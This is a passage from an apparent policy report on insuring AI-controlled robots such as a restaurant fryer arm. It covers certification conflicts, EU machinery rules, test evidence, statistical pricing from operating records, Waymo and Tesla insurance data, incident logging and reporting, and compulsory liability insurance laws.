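Most certifiers are less independent than the bodies that crash-test cars. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, made the comparison when he told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, crash-test Toyota's cars. In the US, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety buys cars with insurers' money and publishes bad results as well as good ones. A robot maker normally chooses and pays its certifier, and doesn't have to tell anyone if its robot fails. A certifier known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

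AIUC has a further conflict of interest. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while the vendor picks the auditor. He compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that lenient certificates would cost them money when insured systems failed. This argument is reasonable for an insurer that pays its own claims, but weaker for a company that passes most of its losses on to other insurers.

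Better evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when actual emissions were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

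Robot laboratories in rich countries are probably more honest than those auditors were, because accreditation bodies check their work and they have valuable reputations to protect. Still, the experiment suggests some cheap precautions. An insurer could choose the laboratory from a list, ask for the results of failed tests as well as passed ones, and pay to repeat a few tests on robot arms already in use. Several insurers could share that cost, as they did for crash tests. State licensing is another possibility, though it needs a law.

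### What EU law will require of AI in machines

The Machinery Regulation sets its strictest rules for AI that protects people. If a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it. A learned vision system that stops an arm when it sees a hand could fall under this rule. The regulation's definitions don't cover "self-evolving", so a maker might argue that a model which stops learning before sale doesn't count. Even then, devices that detect people need an independent assessment unless the maker follows approved standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

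Most robot arms are not on the list of machines that need outside assessment. If a learned model only decides how an arm moves the basket, and a conventional safety layer limits those movements, the maker could therefore normally assess the arm in-house. The regulation still requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space.

The regulation also creates records that an insurer would want. A machine must be able to show which safety software it is running, so an inspector could easily note the version. Makers must enable a five-year log of safety software versions and, for self-evolving systems, keep data on safety decisions for a year. But these logs exist only to prove compliance to the authorities, so an insurer that wants them will have to ask for them in a contract.

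The EU's AI Act would have added its own duties for high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and told the European Commission to write equivalent rules into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, says that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. An article in Social Europe called the change worrying because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and workers can die if it fails.

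According to the British government's analysis, reproduced in Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category subject to third-party assessment. This includes categories where makers can avoid that assessment by following approved standards. The government expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions for now, so the high-risk rules may affect few robots at first. AI that only automates a task or improves performance doesn't count as a safety function, so the software that chooses a cooking time would be exempt.

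For insurers, the Machinery Regulation may matter most after an accident. If a self-evolving robot arm left its defined movement space and burned a cook, it would probably not have met a mandatory safety requirement, so a court would presume that the arm was defective under the EU's new product liability rules. The maker's product liability insurer therefore has a financial reason to read the compliance file before selling the policy.

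### A test file for the fryer robot

The author compiled the following list from the standards and tests above, and no insurer or standards body has adopted it. The list is for a fixed robot arm at a commercial fryer. An insurer could ask the maker for most of the items once per model.

| Evidence | What it should contain | When to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of certificates | The standard, edition, model, software version and use that each one covers | When any of these changes |
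| Risk assessment | Jams, cleaning, reaching over the oil, teenage staff and a guard left open | After a new menu item, layout or serious near miss |
| Stopping test | Time and distance at top speed with the heaviest basket, and the separation calculation | After any change to the sensors, brakes, speed or load |
| Power-cut test | Proof that the gripper holds the basket and the fryer's heat goes off | After a hardware change |
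| Detection test | Misses and false stops with gloved, wet and floury hands, steam, glare and a displaced camera | After any update to the detection software |
| Splash test | How far oil travels during a normal lift, a sudden stop and a collision with the fryer | After a change of basket, speed or movement software |
| Fire test | Proof that the arm doesn't block the extinguishing spray or restart the fryer | After a change to the arm, fryer or nozzles |
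| Update record | Each version, what changed, and which tests the maker repeated | With every update |
| Site check | Photographs of the guard and layout, and a stop test by the installer | At installation and each year |

The splash and detection tests matter most because none of the certificates Miso has announced cover them. Even with the file, an insurer would need a record of actual use to estimate the number of burns per year.

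Cost is the main obstacle. If the full set of tests cost $200,000, as in the earlier warehouse example, that would be about $14,300 for each of Miso's 14 arms, or nearly a quarter of an arm's annual rent. An insurer covering such a small fleet could reasonably start with the stopping, power-cut and splash tests and ask for the rest as the maker sells more robots. Those first tests need little more than an arm, a fryer and a few days.

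## How much operating history does an insurer need to price a robot?

An insurer can price a robot that has no operating history, as Tokio Marine HCC did with household humanoids in Britain. But it takes millions of hours of use to show from accident records that serious injuries are rare, and tens of millions to show that one model is safer than another. Few robot fleets will reach either figure soon, so insurers have to combine each operator's record with data from other machines, near misses and tests. Driverless cars have the best records so far, but insurers still have to guess how safe the cars will be in a new city or with a new software version.

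### What a clean record can show

Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at a steady average rate of r per hour. The probability that it causes none in n hours is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn = 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record of n hours would therefore be unlikely. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

An insurer needs 3 million hours without a serious injury to show that the rate of such injuries is below one per million hours. That is 1,500 robots working 2,000 hours each. If one serious injury occurs, the insurer needs about 4.7 million hours. Miso's 14 fryer arms, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 107 years to reach 3 million.

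After one year without a serious injury, the upper bound for those 14 arms would be 107 serious injuries per million hours, or about one per arm every five years. The arms are probably much safer than that, but an insurer can't prove it from their injury record alone.

Comparing two models takes longer. If one seriously injures somebody once per million hours and the other twice, an insurer needs roughly 24 million hours of operation from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. That would take 12,000 robots of each model a year, at 2,000 hours per robot. So for a long time, insurers won't be able to use serious injury records to decide which fryer arm deserves a discount.

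### How much an operator's own record counts

Insurers combine a small record with the average for similar businesses, a method called credibility weighting:

expected rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the operator's exposure, for example in robot-years, and k reflects how much of the difference between operators' records is due to luck. If k is 100 robot-years, the record of an operator with five robot-years gets a weight of 5/105, or about 5%.

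Suppose similar operators average two claims per 100 robot-years. An operator with no claims in five robot-years then gets an expected rate of about 1.9 per 100, which is 5% below average. If it has one claim, its own rate is 20 per 100 and its expected rate rises to about 2.9, or 43% above average. A small operator therefore loses much more from one accident than it gains from a clean record, which gives it a reason to hide the accident.

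The table assumes that each robot works 2,000 hours in a year and injures nobody seriously, and that k is 100 robot-years.

| Robots | Hours | Upper bound per million hours | Weight on own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 300 | 5% |
| 14 | 28,000 | 107 | 12% |
| 100 | 200,000 | 15 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 3,000,000 | 1 | 94% |

If claims arrive at random, k equals the average claim rate divided by the variance of operators' true rates. In the example, a k of 100 means that a typical operator's true rate differs from the average by about 1.4 claims per 100 robot-years. If operators were more alike, k would be larger and the insurer would give less weight to any one operator's record. With a new kind of robot, nobody knows how much operators differ, so the underwriter has to guess k as well.

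*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the method to 648 Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, when the cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities. Phoenix, with 47 million miles, got a weight of 0.46, and Austin, with 7 million, got 0.12. These weights imply a k of about 56 million miles. Austin had 10.2 reported crashes per million miles against an average of 5.6, and the weighted estimate was 6.1. Many of these crashes were minor or somebody else's fault, so an insurer pricing only liability claims would have far fewer events and would probably give each city even less weight.

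### Getting more from fewer hours

The simplest remedy is for the maker to pool data from all its customers. If 300 restaurants have five arms each, one restaurant's record is of little use alone, but together the arms run for 3 million hours a year. The insurer can use the pooled data to calculate an average injury rate for that model, and use that rate as the starting point for a restaurant with no history. This works only if the maker reports all the hours and all the injuries, including those at restaurants that returned the robot.

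Near misses happen more often than injuries. Suppose the insurer knows that for every serious injury, somebody comes within reach of a moving arm 200 times. At one serious injury per million hours, 50 robots would have only a 10% chance of causing one in a year, but they would record about 20 near misses. If they recorded 60, the insurer would have good reason to raise the price or send an engineer.

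The ratio of near misses to serious injuries is hard to know. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the insurer Travelers, popularised the use of such a ratio in 1931, putting it at 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. Later safety researchers doubted that any such ratio holds generally, because serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. A robot with a better sensor may also record more near misses only because it detects more of them.

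Simulation can provide evidence from accidents that were averted. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix with 18 actual contacts. Waymo also simulated what the car would have done in cases where a trained operator took over from the software, and predicted 29 more contacts. The maker of a kitchen robot could run similar simulations whenever a cook pressed the emergency stop.

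Waymo also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with its software, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024). This is a good test of whether the software avoids mistakes people make, but it can't reveal mistakes only the software would make, because those don't appear in records of human crashes.

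An insurer can also use data from similar machines or places. Jang estimated crash rates for hypothetical Waymo services in Miami, Boston and Denver by giving more weight to cities with similar streets, so the Boston estimate relied mainly on data from San Francisco. For Miami, the 95% range ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimates for the three cities, 0.7 to 1.2, are hard to believe because none of the four existing cities had fewer than 2.9. The model probably can't distinguish a safe software version from one that drove few miles, since Waymo's published mileage isn't split by version. In tests on the existing cities, weighting by similarity predicted no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. Jang calculates that showing an advantage would take about 12 cities.

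For a fryer arm, the obvious source of comparison data is other industrial arms. Their records may be a fair guide to how often brakes and emergency stops fail, but not to how often a learned controller spills oil.

### Why some hours count for less

Standard insurance mathematics assumes that risk stays roughly the same, and human drivers as a group do change slowly. Jang treats each software release as a sudden change in what the insurer is covering. If an insurer counted only the hours since the last update, and the maker updated 1,500 robots every month, the insurer would never have more than 250,000 hours of data. After a month without a serious injury, the upper bound on the injury rate would be 12 serious injuries per million hours instead of one. Ignoring all earlier hours would be too harsh if the update only changed a menu, so the insurer would need the maker's update record to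 decide how many to count.

A new site can also expose a machine to conditions that its record doesn't include. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service in May 2026 after its cars couldn't cope with floods, and many millions of miles in Phoenix would have done little to prepare them for that. Allianz Partners will insure Waymo's fleets for its launches in London and Munich, according to PYMNTS, so it has to price coverage in cities where Waymo has no record of carrying passengers.

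Records that omit hours of use are a more basic problem. Ten injuries could mean that a robot model is dangerous or that a great many of the robots are in use. Total hours can also mislead if half of them come from a night shift when nobody is in the building. For pricing injury risk, the most useful measure of use would be hours with a person nearby, which the robot's sensors could count.

Finally, the 3/n rule treats each hour as an independent chance of failure. That is reasonable for a worn cable but not for a software fault that every robot shares. If the vision system fails to recognise a new type of black glove, 1,500 robots can run for a year without incident and then all become dangerous when a chain changes its glove supplier. A long clean record is therefore much weaker evidence against shared faults than against ordinary accidents.

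### Driverless cars, the best-measured case

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have compared liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Their larger study, from late 2024, covers 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its human benchmark came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer per mile than human drivers. Compared with drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

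Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over the same distance, compared with Waymo's two. For two claims, the upper-bound formula uses 6.3 instead of 3. Even at that bound, Waymo's claim rate would be about 75% lower than the human rate.

The companies did the research themselves, using Waymo's own claims and mileage, and both gain if people trust driverless cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* criticizes their first, smaller study for estimating how many miles the insured human drivers travelled. But even if people had driven 25% further than estimated, a 92% reduction would still be 90%. A harder problem is that the human drivers were grouped by where they lived but did some of their driving elsewhere, including on freeways that Waymo's cars rarely used. Injury claims can also arrive years after a crash.

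The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, made a separate comparison using crash reports. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes in the same places and years. Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

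Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result isn't much cause for worry because the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the average human rate across the four areas, people would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer would change the result by over 40%.

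The study also left out interstates and freeways, where Waymo didn't yet operate without a driver. Waymo's June 2026 recall followed reports of cars driving into closed construction zones on freeways, so the study would have given an insurer no evidence about the kind of road where that fault appeared.

Waymo's latest figures show 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). That is an 82% reduction (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*), which implies about 185 actual injury crashes. Waymo calculated the reduction itself, but it is close to IIHS's 81%.

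There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often, but that isn't enough to set their premium, because one large American verdict could cost an insurer more than it saves from many avoided claims.

### Half price when the software drives

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners that charges about 50% less per mile when the car's driving software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is on, though the driver must still supervise it. For example, if the policy charges 10 cents a mile for manual driving, somebody who drives 10,000 miles a year and uses FSD for 6,000 of them pays $700 instead of $1,000.

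Lemonade connects to the car through Tesla's own data service, so it can tell which miles the software drove without asking the owner. The policy originally required Tesla's Hardware 4 computer and a minimum software version (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*). Lemonade also uses the FSD version to predict risk, and it promised to cut prices further as the software becomes safer. In October Lemonade (2026) extended the policy to Teslas with the older Hardware 3 computer, which run a lighter version of FSD. An insurer should assess the lighter version's risk separately until it has data from enough miles to show that the two versions are similarly safe.

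The discount is based partly on Tesla's own safety data, which is weaker evidence than Waymo's record. Owners may turn FSD on where driving is easy and take over where it is difficult, so the software's miles could have fewer crashes even if it drove no better than they do. The driver also supervises FSD and can prevent crashes, so a lower crash rate with FSD on reflects both the software and the driver.

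Even so, Lemonade's pricing comes closer to rewarding a safer machine than any published robot policy does. The tracking devices in the earlier driver study measured how people drove, whereas Lemonade also prices the software. If other insurers did the same for robots, a restaurant could pay less per hour for an arm with a safer software version, and the maker could advertise the saving. The insurer would need reliable data on which version was running and when. APCIA (2026), a US insurers' trade body, has asked for this data for cars, so that insurers can identify the driving system and software in each vehicle.

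### What to record in a robot's log

Accident investigators need to know what the robot sensed, what it decided and what it then did. For an arm at a fryer, a useful log would contain:

- the software version, the safety settings and every change to them, with the name of whoever made it
- each command, with its sender and the exact time
- camera and sensor data from shortly before and after any contact, sudden stop or override
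- what the software thought it saw, the movement it planned and the movement the arm made
- total running hours, and hours with somebody nearby

The planned and actual movements both matter because engineers may not be able to recreate the accident later. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes this problem in AI software that does office tasks. Such software may behave differently when given the same task again, and it often records too little to show what happened. An accident involving a robot with a learned controller could be just as hard to reconstruct unless the robot saves its decisions as it makes them.

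The log also helps determine which policy pays when a hack, a software fault or a bad set-up could have caused the accident. The table shows how an investigator might tell these causes apart.

| Evidence | Hack | Software fault | Bad set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Some come from an unknown sender or a stolen login | All come from authorised senders | All come from authorised senders |
| Software and settings | Somebody changed them outside an approved update | They match the maker's release | They don't suit the site, such as a movement area that includes the aisle |
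| Detection and planning | Normal until the intruder interferes | The software mistakes a hand for a basket, or plans a dangerous movement | The software works as intended within the wrong limits |
| Other robots of the model | Trouble spreads between connected machines | The same fault appears at other sites with the same version | Other sites have no problem |
| Cover most likely in question | Cyber, or a cyber exclusion in another policy | The maker's product liability | The integrator's or restaurant's general liability |

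Real cases will be less clear-cut, since a hacker may exploit a software fault that a bad set-up left exposed. A cyber policy may also be little help to a burned customer. Hinton reports that, according to the broker WTW, these policies usually limit bodily injury cover to mental anguish and emotional distress.

Hinton describes how Upstream, a vehicle-monitoring company moving into robots, builds a profile of each machine's normal behaviour and looks for departures from it. Normal behaviour varies by site, because a robot in a cold store behaves differently from the same model on a factory floor. Comparing thousands of machines can also reveal patterns that nobody would notice in one. But the method needs data from the machines, and early robot fleets often send little. When Hinton asked about this, Upstream's chief executive replied that robot companies understood the need to send as much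 as possible. That doesn't help an insurer whose customer's robot sent almost nothing. Upstream also didn't answer a question about whether its two insurer investors use its data in underwriting.

An insurer must also be allowed to see the log. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' trade body, noted in 2025 that no clear legal framework settles who owns the data from automated vehicles or who can access it. APCIA wants the vehicle's owner to control the data and authorise its use for pricing and claims. The maker owns a rented fryer arm, so the same rule would leave the restaurant without control of the data. The restaurant would do better to negotiate access before signing the contract. It should also ask for a copy stored away from the robot, because an intruder who can move the arm may be able to delete the log.

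### What existing incident records miss

US employers must tell the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) about a death at work within eight hours, and about a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. They don't have to report a cook's burn if the cook is treated and sent home the same day. The reports have no field for robot involvement, so researchers search the written descriptions for mentions of robots. In 2024 Nathan Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015–2022. Larry Layne, a government researcher, had earlier found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 in a separate federal count.

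These numbers probably miss cases in which nobody wrote "robot". They also can't be used to calculate an accident rate, because OSHA collects the hours that employees work but not the hours that robots run. When a robot arm strikes a worker, an insurer of AI-controlled machines would first ask whether the arm used a learned model or a fixed program, but the accident descriptions rarely include that information.

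The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. This is the only national collection of its kind, but it doesn't cover kitchen arms or warehouse humanoids. Companies also don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety judged that 50 crashes involving Cruise robotaxis and 10 involving Zoox robotaxis were serious enough to report to the police, but it couldn't calculate a crash rate for either company without their mileage. Waymo discloses its driverless mileage voluntarily.

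Even the crash counts needed a lot of cleaning. Teoh and colleagues removed hundreds of duplicates, then about a quarter of the remaining reports because, for instance, the automation was off or no real crash had occurred. They judged only 22% of the 736 crashes left serious enough for a police report. Until a change in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while entering a car park could count as a crash. Human drivers, by contrast, leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues conclude that reading each description by hand won't remain practical as fleets grow. Jergler (2026) notes in *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* that companies don't have to say whether a human driver was involved in their miles.

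Public AI incident databases cover a wider range of incidents but collect them less rigorously. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, relies largely on news stories that people submit. It will probably include a robotaxi that hits a dog in San Francisco but miss a cook burned by a machine in a small town. These databases show what can go wrong, but an insurer can't use them to estimate how often it does.

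Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required makers of connected products to warn the authorities within 24 hours about security weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. According to Upstream, this includes robots. The requirement may help to identify hacks, but not software faults or bad set-ups.

### A confidential database, and the fear of lawsuits

CSIS proposes that NIST, a government laboratory, run an AI incident database modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers can't price AI without data on how often losses occur and how large they are.

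The aviation system began in 1976 and has received more than two million reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. If somebody reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

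A robot version of NASA's voluntary reporting system could catch faults before they hurt anyone. If six restaurants reported that an arm restarted after a jam while somebody was still reaching in, the maker and its insurer would have a warning that no single kitchen could have given them. But a voluntary system wouldn't provide the loss frequency that CSIS wants. Reports may rise because robots have become more dangerous or because people have become more willing to report, a problem NASA warns users about in its own data.

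CSIS's design has two tracks, and for robots it would be sensible to make one compulsory and the other voluntary. Makers would have to report serious injuries, along with running hours and software versions, so that insurers could calculate injury rates. Near misses and suspected causes would go into the voluntary track, which would be confidential.

Makers may still fear that a near-miss report will end up in court. If a company reports that its robot arm mistook a hand for a basket, and the arm later burns somebody, the customer's lawyer will use the report to argue that the company knew of the danger. A regulator's promise not to fine the company doesn't prevent that. Lawyers for hacked companies often discouraged written findings for the same reason. Removing names from reports protects robot makers less than it protects pilots, because so few companies make fryer arms that a description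 of the fault may identify the maker.

A 2005 US federal law on patient safety is a possible model. Courts generally can't use the analyses that hospitals prepare for approved patient-safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records. A similar rule for robots would protect an engineer's report to the database but leave the robot's log available to the burned customer. If the log were protected too, a maker could hide evidence of a dangerous arm by sending it to the database. The protection would also have to bind insurers, because an operator will report fewer near misses if each one might raise its premium at renewal.

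## What could lawmakers do to make insurance improve robot safety?

Lawmakers could probably improve safety most by requiring operators to carry enough liability insurance to cover a serious injury, and by letting injured people collect from the insurer without proving fault. Both measures would give insurers a stronger reason to care how a robot behaves. Several US states are trying or considering a different approach, in which a firm whose AI system passes an outside check has that count somewhat in its favor in court. This could increase demand for testing, but giving the check too much weight would weaken the liability that makes firms want safer robots.

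### Where cover is already compulsory

Driverless cars have the most developed rules. According to PYMNTS, 38 US states regulate liability insurance for these cars. The required minimum is lowest in Arkansas, at $750,000, and highest in California, at $5 million. California also accepts a bond or proof of self-insurance, so a rich company can meet the requirement without an outside insurer.

The rules for delivery robots are much weaker. Florida and Texas each require $100,000 of general liability cover, which would pay 5% of a $2 million injury claim. Florida's minimum applies to all of a company's robots combined, so a company with 500 robots needs no more cover than a company with one.

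South Korea combines insurance with certification. Since November 2023, a delivery robot may use the pavement if it passes a 16-test safety certification, and its operator must insure against injuries and property damage. The certification sets a minimum standard that applies however carefully insurers check the robots. Insurers can use the test results to set their prices, but the law doesn't require them to.

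### How high the limit has to be

A low minimum may compensate some victims without making anyone more careful. In the earlier warehouse example, an operator with $500,000 in assets could cut the yearly chance of a $2 million accident from 1% to 0.4% with a $5,000 sensor. Suppose the law makes it carry cover up to a limit M, and its insurer can verify the sensor and passes on the whole saving. The operator then buys the sensor when

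c < (p0 − p1) × min(L, A + M)

because the insurer pays up to M and the operator can lose its own assets A on top.

| Compulsory limit | Yearly value of the sensor | Does the operator buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 | No |
| $100,000, as for Florida's delivery robots | $3,600 | No |
| $750,000, as for Arkansas's driverless cars | $7,500 | Yes |
| $5 million, as for California's driverless cars | $12,000 | Yes |

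The limit changes the decision only if it exceeds about $333,000. Raising it above $1.5 million adds nothing in this example, because the cover and the operator's assets already pay for the whole loss.

Inflation can make a once-sufficient insurance minimum too low. The US set the minimum liability coverage for most interstate trucks at $750,000 in 1985 and left it there for at least 40 years, while prices roughly tripled. A robot law could avoid this by linking the minimum to inflation. It could also make the minimum high enough to cover one serious injury and raise it with fleet size.

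The law would also have to prohibit certain exclusions. Otherwise an operator could comply by buying a policy with a $5 million limit that excludes generative AI and so might not cover the accidents lawmakers had in mind.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is hurt, usually including the person in the driver's seat. Some summaries wrongly say that the manufacturer must pay. The victim must show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident, but doesn't have to prove a defect or careless driving. Compensation for injuries has no upper limit, while the limit for property damage is £1.2 million.

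The insurer can then recover its money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. This right depends on what the manufacturer owed the victim, so a liability cap in the manufacturer's contract with the car's owner shouldn't reduce the amount the insurer can recover.

The Act also lets an insurance policy exclude compensation for an insured person who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical software update, if that failure caused the accident. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but it can claim the money back from the person who skipped the update.

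A similar rule for robots would help the customer scalded by a fryer arm. The restaurant's insurer would pay for the burn and then argue with the maker over the cause, using far more money and expertise than the customer has. It would also have a reason to ask for the arm's logs and test results before selling the policy. The restaurant's premium would rise, because its insurer would have to pay for some accidents where no one could be proved at fault. But the increase would probably be larger for an arm that spills more oil, as lawmakers would want.

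The rule works for cars partly because motorists already have to buy insurance and vehicles have registration numbers. To apply it to robots, a state would first need a register showing who operates and insures each one.

### How firms could avoid the pressure

A large company can insure itself through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout would bar the most advanced AI developers from using pure captives to meet any insurance mandate, because a captive shares its parent's optimism and its interest in moving quickly. The argument is weaker for an ordinary robot operator. A warehouse company with billions in assets already bears its own losses, so using a captive leaves most of its incentive to be careful in place, although the public loses an outsider's assessment of the robots.

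A company could put its robots in a subsidiary with almost no assets and insure that subsidiary only for the legal minimum. If the minimum is low, the parent could avoid paying for damage above the insured amount, so it would have less reason to prevent that damage. Lawmakers could require thinly funded subsidiaries to carry more insurance or make the parent guarantee their debts.

Operators may also look for the cheapest insurer, even if it is financially weak. Trout suggests accepting only insurers with a strong financial rating, such as an A from the rating agency AM Best. Without such a rule, weak insurers could win customers by charging too little, and some might fail before paying their claims.

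Small operators have the opposite problem, because the cost of an insurer's assessment could drive out even careful ones, as the Texas bond rule may have done. The state could reduce this cost by having an approved laboratory assess each model once and share the results with every insurer. It could also create an insurance pool that must accept operators whom ordinary insurers reject. The pool would have to charge riskier operators more, unlike Michigan's failed fuel-tank fund, which charged a flat fee.

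### Insurers as gatekeepers

If the law requires insurance, an insurer that refuses to sell it can effectively ban a machine. CSIS acknowledges that this is uncomfortable, because nobody elects insurers and they don't have to weigh the public interest beyond their own losses. State regulators supervise insurers' solvency and treatment of customers, but generally don't tell them which risks to accept.

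CSIS answers that legislation is often politically impossible or out of date by the time it passes. Its best example is cybersecurity, where federal laws covered only a few sectors and underwriters' demands shaped what most companies did. Most insurers learned little about which protections worked, so the example is weak evidence that insurers set good rules. It does support the narrower point that imperfect private rules may take effect years before public ones.

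Insurers might also lobby to limit liability instead of working to prevent accidents. Trout cites a study of the major US liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little evidence that the insurance lobby had much effect. Trout is more concerned that effective private regulation will leave governments without their own expertise.

Lawmakers could reduce these problems without taking over underwriting. They could require insurers to publish their safety conditions for robots, give written reasons for refusing coverage, and share inspection findings with the safety regulator.

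### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout's proposal for compulsory AI insurance is the most detailed, but it has little to do with ordinary robots. It compares two mandates for the AI industry. The first is broad and shallow, requiring many developers and users to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, but allowing exclusions and captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure). Trout expects insurers to compete for this business, do little analysis and wait for claims, so this mandate would hardly improve safety.

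The second mandate would apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and only to named catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each company would need about $2 billion of cover or more, with no exclusions for the named risks. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the amount covered. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million.

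Trout sees that shortage as an opportunity for the government to encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, as the nuclear utilities did. The government would also threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers didn't. Either way, one specialised insurer would cover the whole industry. It would have a strong reason to study possible disasters, and no rivals to copy its research.

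Hardly any of this applies to a cook's burn, because Trout sees much less potential in small risks and there are far more restaurants than advanced AI developers. The prices don't apply either, since at 6–10% of the limit, $1 million of cover would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a year, at least as much as renting a fryer arm.

Trout's case for combining the mandate with strict liability is still useful. It rests partly on how courts judge negligence. They tend to compare a firm with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping standards low. Under strict liability, that insurer would save money from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The same would be true of a single pool for kitchen robots.

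The focus on large, correlated losses, such as those from a faulty update to a whole fleet, is also useful. An insurance mandate for the supplier of a widely used robot model would resemble Trout's narrow mandate and address a risk that a restaurant's $1 million policy can't.

### Credit in court for verified systems

Three states have considered laws under which approved private organisations check AI systems and the result counts in a lawsuit. Participation is voluntary in all three.

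| | Connecticut, Public Act 26-100 | California, SB 813 | Ohio, House Bill 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law. The pilot runs from October 2027 to March 2031. | Law since September 2026. The state has until January 2028 to set its criteria for verifiers. | Bill. The last step listed by September 2026 was a committee hearing in March. |
| Effect in an injury lawsuit | Either side may be able to use the verification as evidence, but only about the harms it covered. | An audit to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case. | The court presumes that the defendant isn't liable. |
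| How a defendant loses the benefit | By acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring its corrections | The court decides how much weight to give the audit. | The injured person proves that one of several listed failings caused the injury. |

Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026) sets out the state's pilot, which allows at most five approved verifiers. A company can't use its verification as a defence against state enforcement action. Each verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in where or how people use it, so moving a robot's model from a warehouse to a kitchen should lead to a new check.

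The pilot covers AI models, not whole machines. A verifier could assess how a fryer arm's model reacts to a hand, but the restaurant's safety guard and the arm's gripper would probably fall outside its scope. The state must finish evaluating the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Few serious robot injuries are likely in that time, so the evaluation will have to rely mostly on whether companies took part and what the verifiers found.

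The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have made certification a complete defence to injury and property damage claims, except for intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and a group representing consumers' lawyers opposed it. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that a later version replaced the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators then dropped the presumption too. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may charge the company it assesses but may not make the fee depend on the result. However, the company still chooses its verifier.

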